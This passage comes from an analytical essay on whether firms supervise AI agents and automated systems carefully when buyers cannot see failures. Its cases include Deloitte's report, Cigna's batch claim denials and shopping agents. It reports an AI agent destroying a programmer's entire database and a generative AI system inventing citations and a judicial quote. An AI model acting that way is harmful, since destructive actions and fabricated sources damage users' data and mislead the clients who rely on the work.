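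If Amazon did tighten its checks, it moved in the direction the theory predicts, but competition for careful suppliers probably wasn't the main reason. A shop whose checkout doesn't work loses sales immediately, whether or not its customers know why. Amazon would have had much the same reason to act even if nobody outside the company had heard about the AI tools.

Individual programmers can bear the whole loss when an agent fails. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost his data while using Claude Code to update a website. Someone in his position is almost certain to notice the failure and knows which tool caused it, so the theory predicts that he will restrict what the agent can do next time. It doesn't predict that other programmers will do the same, unless they hear about his experience and think it could happen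 to them.

As Claude Code users in general gain experience, they individually approve fewer of the agent's actions but, as described earlier, interrupt it more often. Carelessness among them would count against the prediction, because programmers are better placed than most people to notice an agent's mistakes, but the interruptions suggest that they have not become careless.

Security flaws may go unnoticed until an attacker exploits them, possibly years after the customer paid for the program. The theory therefore predicts that firms will be more willing to skip security reviews than to skip the tests that keep a website running, even when a stolen database would cost more than a six-hour outage.

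### Consultancy reports

A client usually hires a consultancy because it lacks the time or expertise to do the work itself, which also makes it hard for the client to check the result. In December 2024, the Australian government's employment department commissioned Deloitte to review a system that automatically penalizes jobseekers. Deloitte charged A$440,000, and the department published the report on July 4, 2025. City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report* reports that no one pointed out the errors until August.

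That person was Chris Rudge, a specialist in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney. According to Accounting Times, he found more than a dozen fabricated points attributed to his own colleagues. The report also cited academic papers that didn't exist and quoted a sentence that a federal judge never wrote. Anyone could have found these errors by looking up the sources, which would have taken minutes each. The department had paid for the report and presumably read it, but only someone who knew the supposed sources personally became suspicious.

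The government published a corrected version of Deloitte's report on a Friday before a long weekend, three months after the original. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, counted more than a dozen deleted references and footnotes. Deloitte acknowledged using a generative AI system and agreed to refund part of its fee, but maintained that the errors did not affect the findings or recommendations.

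Publication made this discovery much more likely. Suppose one reader in 200 knows a subject well enough to recognize an invented source. If ten people in the client's office read a report, there is about a 5 percent chance that at least one of them will notice. If a thousand people read it, the chance is more than 99 percent. Much consultancy work never leaves the client's office. A firm that was only as careful as its clients could detect would therefore check its published reports more carefully than the rest.

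The case fits the prediction that the buyer won't notice, but it is weaker evidence about which way practice is moving. A month after the refund, Fortune (2025) reported similar allegations about a Deloitte report for a Canadian government. Deloitte may have written that report before the Australian affair, so the allegations don't show that it failed to learn from it. Clients could also respond by asking consultancies to disclose their use of AI or to verify every citation. But citations are the easiest part of a report to verify, and a consultancy could fix them all and still leave an agent's weak analysis unchecked. The client would then have even less reason to suspect the analysis.

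### Health insurance claims

Patients know immediately when an insurer refuses to pay, but the refusal letter doesn't show how carefully anyone considered the claim. PxDx, a matching algorithm from the early 2010s at the American insurer Cigna, shows how long this can continue. It is not an AI agent, but it raised the same question about human approval. The software flagged claims in which the treatment did not match an approved list of diagnoses, and Cigna's doctors then signed the refusals in batches.

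ProPublica and The Capitol Forum exposed Cigna's system in 2023, more than a decade after the company introduced it. Internal records showed that doctors had refused over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to about 100 hours of work, compared with 15,000 hours if they had spent three minutes on each claim.

Fast approval also changed which claims were worth refusing. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It expected to refuse about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim. Former executives said that an ordinary refusal, which a nurse and a doctor review, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. At that cost, refusing these claims would have been more expensive than paying them, but skipping the review made thousands of new refusals profitable.

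Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings and did not deny anyone care, because patients had already received treatment. One former executive replied that Cigna had been paying these claims before it introduced the system.

Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician with more medical knowledge and patience than most people, appealed when Cigna refused to cover his $350 blood test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer decided that it had been necessary.

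Appeals reveal only some of the mistakes in other kinds of health insurance too. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) gives figures for Medicare Advantage, the private plans in America's public insurance program for older people. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12 percent of the 3.2 million refusals in 2023, and more than 80 percent of the appeals succeeded. The appealed cases were probably stronger than average. But if even a fifth of the refusals that nobody appealed were wrong, about 560,000 mistakes would have gone uncorrected, compared with roughly 300,000 successful appeals. Potter also describes a lawsuit alleging that only 0.2 percent of patients appealed refusals based on an algorithm that UnitedHealth used, although about 90 percent of those appeals succeeded. Potter is a longtime critic of the industry, and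 UnitedHealth is contesting the suit.

Tracing a refusal to a particular practice is difficult even in court. Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, the judge accepted Cigna's argument that three of them had no standing to claim that PxDx had refused their treatment, but part of the case went ahead. By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed to keep arguing until March 2027 about whether the remaining patients could represent everyone affected.

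Lawmakers moved somewhat faster. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) describes state laws that let only licensed professionals refuse care on medical grounds, and others that require insurers to disclose their use of AI or open it to inspection. Many insurers also pledged in 2025 that medical professionals would review clinical refusals of prior authorization (approval before treatment). That pledge might not cover a system like PxDx, which refused claims after treatment. State insurance laws also generally don't apply to the plans that cover most workers insured through an employer.

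A rule requiring a doctor's approval would not necessarily have prevented Cigna's refusals, because its doctors did approve them. PYMNTS notes that many state bills don't specify how thorough human review must be. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem a "toothless human-in-the-loop" and reports that fewer than a quarter of insurers tell doctors and hospitals when they have used AI.

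The decade of hidden batch refusals strongly supports the first half of the prediction, that practice will slip while outsiders can't see it. Almost any outcome would fit the second half, that it will slip until regulators or courts intervene, because the prediction doesn't specify when they will. The new laws are also not evidence that insurers' doctors now spend longer on each claim.

### Payments and shopping

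Customers usually notice if a shopping agent buys the wrong thing, but they may not know whom to blame. The mistake could come from the agent, the company that runs it, the shop's product description or the customer's own instructions. Loosemore (2026) points out in *Know Your Agent* that an agent working inside a customer's own browser may look to the shop like an ordinary customer. Digital Commerce 360 warns that this complicates fraud detection.

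Signed authorizations can show what the customer allowed, but only if the agent provides them. Loosemore therefore recommends protections that work even when a shop can't recognize an agent, such as spending caps, receipts, a way to undo the purchase and a fresh confirmation from the customer before anything unusual or irreversible. If firms follow this advice, agents will be able to buy groceries without asking long before they can buy a car that way. That matches the prediction, but the advice isn't evidence of what firms do.

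There is little evidence either way because agents rarely buy things on their own yet. Visits to American online shops from generative AI services grew by 4,700 percent in the year to July 2025, but from a tiny base, and most of those visitors were people doing research. They were also less likely to buy than other visitors.

Klarna's new shopping assistant may be a better test. Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026), a company announcement from November, promises that the assistant will find the best product and price, buy it and let the customer pay only when the order arrives. At launch, customers could only join a waiting list. Delayed payment protects customers whose order never comes, much as a guarantee would. But Klarna's ordinary business is letting customers pay later, so the offer is weak evidence of how carefully the company checks the assistant.

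It also doesn't protect customers from poor value. Someone who pays $58 for headphones that another shop sells for $50 is likely to be satisfied with them and use the assistant again. "Best price" is a credence quality for anyone who doesn't repeat the search, and people use an agent to avoid searching themselves. The theory therefore predicts that firms will be careful about delivering the right goods and less careful about finding the best deal, especially if they earn commission from the shops.

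### Why known cases are a biased sample

All of these failures became public, so they are weak evidence of how common carelessness is. Suppose 100 consultancies and 100 online shops use agents carelessly, and outsiders discover 2 of the consultancies and 60 of the shops. Newspapers would carry thirty times as many stories about shops as about consultancies, although the two groups were equally careless. If a use of agents never makes the news, it could be very safe, or its failures could be very hard for outsiders to discover.

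The bias also affects which responses to failure get reported. Reporters are more likely to write about a company that dramatically reverses its policy than one that changes nothing, but a company embarrassed about replacing people with AI may rehire them without announcing it. Events are also easy to explain after they have happened, so the table's fit with famous cases is only weak evidence for it.

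Even so, buyers seldom uncovered the problem themselves. Bank staff knew about the rising number of calls, an academic recognized the false references, and reporters with internal records discovered the 1.2-second reviews. Amazon's shoppers saw the outage but learned about AI's possible role from journalists. The five questions probably understate visibility where employees can speak up or outside experts can examine a firm's work, and they may overstate how much customers learn on their own.

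### Data that could test the predictions

A better test would measure how carefully many firms supervise their agents, including firms that have never had a scandal, before and after outsiders can see that supervision more clearly. American health insurance may soon allow such a test. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* reports that from January 1, 2027, Utah will require insurers to publish their approval and denial statistics and disclose their use of AI. Since July 2026, Iowa has required a qualified reviewer to make the final decision on refusals that involve AI, with a written explanation to the patient.

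Researchers could compare insurers in Utah with those in Iowa and in states that changed nothing. If the typical review of a refusal lengthened from 40 to 75 seconds in Utah, from 40 to 60 in Iowa and not at all elsewhere, that would suggest that Utah's publicity had an effect beyond that of a review requirement. But Utah's law also regulates how insurers reach their decisions, so the difference might not be due to publicity alone. Insurers that operate in several states might also change their procedures everywhere, which would make the law's effect look smaller than it was.

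Review times are easy to collect because insurers already have records of when each reviewer opened and closed a file, including from before the laws took effect. But the times are also easy to fake, so independent doctors should re-examine a random sample of refusals without knowing which insurer made them. The sample would include the many patients who never appeal, and the re-examination would show whether the extra seconds improved the decisions. The dispute over restaurant grades in Los Angeles is a good reason to also collect several years of earlier data.

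An experiment would be more convincing. An online marketplace for bookkeepers could measure how many planted bad invoices each firm stopped, then show clients the results for a randomly chosen half of the firms. If 40 percent of firms reviewed payments when clients couldn't see the results and 60 percent did when clients could, an experiment with 100 firms in each group would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The firms would have to know which group they were in, because they can't respond to visibility they don't know about.

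Either study should also compare different kinds of buyers. If competition makes firms careful, publishing the results should have the most effect where buyers bear the losses and can easily switch. If firms improved just as much where customers had no choice of supplier, the cause would more likely be fear of regulators, professional pride or embarrassment. If firms did not improve even where informed buyers could easily leave, that would be strong evidence against the claim that visibility makes competition favor care.
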